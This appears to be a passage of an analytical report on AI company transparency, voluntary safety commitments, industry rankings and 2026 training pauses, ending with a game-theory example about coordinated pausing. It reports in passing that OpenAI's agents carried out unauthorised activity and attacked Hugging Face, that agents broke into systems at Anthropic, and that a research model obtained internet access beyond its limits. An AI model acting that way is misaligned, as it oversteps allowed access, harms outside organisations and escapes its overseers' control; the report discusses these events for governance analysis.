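The companies disclosed a good deal that nobody else had found. Australia might never have learned of the intrusion without OpenAI, which has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation would not have searched so hard. But each company chose when to speak and what to include, except in the case of the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had announced before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

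Companies can also limit what independent reviewers see. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore leaves out the warnings in May and June, when OpenAI could still have prevented the attack, and the public has only OpenAI's account of those warnings.

Anthropic's agreement with METR looks better. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, although Anthropic says it will give METR as long as it needs.

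State officials can decide what to ask a company without its consent. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

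Individual incidents can mislead, because a company that investigates itself thoroughly may look worse than one that never checks. Broader comparisons avoid some of this problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on their eight commitments to the Biden administration, which obtained the first commitments in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

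The 16 companies scored 52 per cent on average, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 scored zero.

The study measured disclosure, not conduct, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A developer with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reasons to keep those details from thieves. Wang and colleagues argue that companies should still show how they meet their public commitments, in a way that others can verify. A high score also doesn't prove that a company is in control of its models. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face nine months after the study came out.

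FLI publishes a broader comparison twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received an F. No company earned an A in any category, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

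These grades involve more judgement than the scores for the White House commitments. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, openly considers voluntary promises insufficient, so a harsh assessment from his organisation is to be expected. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer FLI's survey, which may have lowered their grades, and Mistral says the index does not suit a company that publishes its models. However, the index came out on 7 July, so it does not count the Hugging Face attack or anything the companies disclosed afterwards.

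In both comparisons, companies that were free to set their own standards differed widely, so the least careful developer determines how well people are protected from AI agents that might attack their computers.

### Two readings of the pauses

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a good sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or requirement, rather than delaying it for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost even more researchers without the pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and head of ethics had both recently left.

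On a more sceptical reading, the companies acted after the damage was done and can resume whenever they like. Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping". Freedman himself said the length and strength of these efforts would depend partly on market pressure.

Most of the pauses in training came after something had gone wrong, as sceptics say, but companies have sometimes acted earlier. OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's summer pause followed its own discovery of break-ins. However, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and froze its training environments before any known harm from either. OpenAI slowed Astra although the model had played no part in the attack, and it reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results.

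It is harder to show that they did so without legal pressure. By August, OpenAI had seen the government shut down Anthropic's models, and state attorneys general were already interested in the attack. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. The April decisions are better evidence of independent restraint because Anthropic made them two months before the export order, although it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over a different matter.

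Sceptics also complain that companies can end a pause at will, and they are right. On 28 August, OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to restart its largest training run. The following month, a research model still got limited internet access, though this may have had nothing to do with the restarted run. OpenAI responded much better than it had in June, when staff let a test continue after an alert. This time it contained the incident, stopped training its most capable models, and had teams of agents attack its new defences before it resumed.

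But outsiders could not tell when the pause ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and did not announce it until 23 October. During those three weeks, a government or competitor that wanted to respond to the pause, perhaps by slowing down as well, would have been relying on outdated information.

All these pauses were also short. They show that a company will give up several weeks of training, or a particular launch, when it has found a specific problem, but they provide little evidence about whether it would give up its lead for a year.

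### Why companies ask others to restrain them

Many people inside frontier AI companies doubt that their companies could slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,224 employees of frontier developers, warns that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to do so (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

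In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that laboratories host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Starting there makes sense, because a company loses little by hosting evaluators if its rivals refuse to, but could lose a great deal by slowing down alone.

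Economists call this a collective-action problem. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. In an invented example, two companies, A and B, have each finished a model with a safety flaw that would take three months to fix. They compete for sales worth $1 billion. If both launch now or both wait, each earns $500 million. If only one launches now, it earns $800 million and the other earns $200 million.

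Each flawed model has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident, which would cost each company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost trust. Every early launch therefore costs each company $200 million on average, whichever one launched the model. The table subtracts these losses from sales.

| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: $500 million; B: $500 million | A: $0; B: $600 million |
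| **A launches now** | A: $600 million; B: $0 | A: $100 million; B: $100 million |

If B waits, A earns $600 million by launching and $500 million by waiting. If B launches, A earns $100 million by launching and nothing by waiting. So A launches no matter what B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with $100 million each, although they would have earned $500 million each if both had waited.

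A promise to wait doesn't help, because each company still gains $100 million by breaking it. A $150 million fine for launching with a known flaw makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Launching now earns $450 million if the rival waits, less than the $500 million from waiting, and loses $50 million if the rival also launches, when waiting would earn nothing. Both companies therefore wait, and neither pays the fine. This is why a company might sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow voluntarily.

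The result depends heavily on how many customers a delay drives away. If launching first moved only $50 million in sales from one company to the other, instead of $300 million, A would do better to wait whatever B did, even without a law. If B waited, A would earn $350 million by launching and $500 million by waiting. If B launched, A would earn $100 million by launching and $250 million by waiting. Mark Zuckerberg describes roughly this situation when he says that companies have reason enough to be careful.

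Real companies probably face both situations. A two-week delay loses few customers, which fits the pauses of 2026, while a year-long delay might lose most of them. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge depends on a long pause losing most customers. The example also leaves out harm to the public, so even companies that profit from waiting may not wait long enough.

The leading companies may also hope that coordination will keep newcomers out, but the problem in the example would exist even if everyone had good motives.

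*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a pause when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together. They could share one auditor and all pause if any company's model failed its tests. Or the law could require them to test their models and pause if they found dangerous capabilities. In every version, developers resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

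The pauses of 2026 were closest to the voluntary version, except that no outside body set or checked the conditions for resuming. In the example, public pressure works only if it costs an early launcher more than $100 million. An agreement between the companies needs a penalty for leaving and could expose them to antitrust claims. A shared auditor could at least tell each company whether the other was still waiting. This would have been useful in August, when OpenAI announced a pause while Anthropic was quietly carrying out its own.
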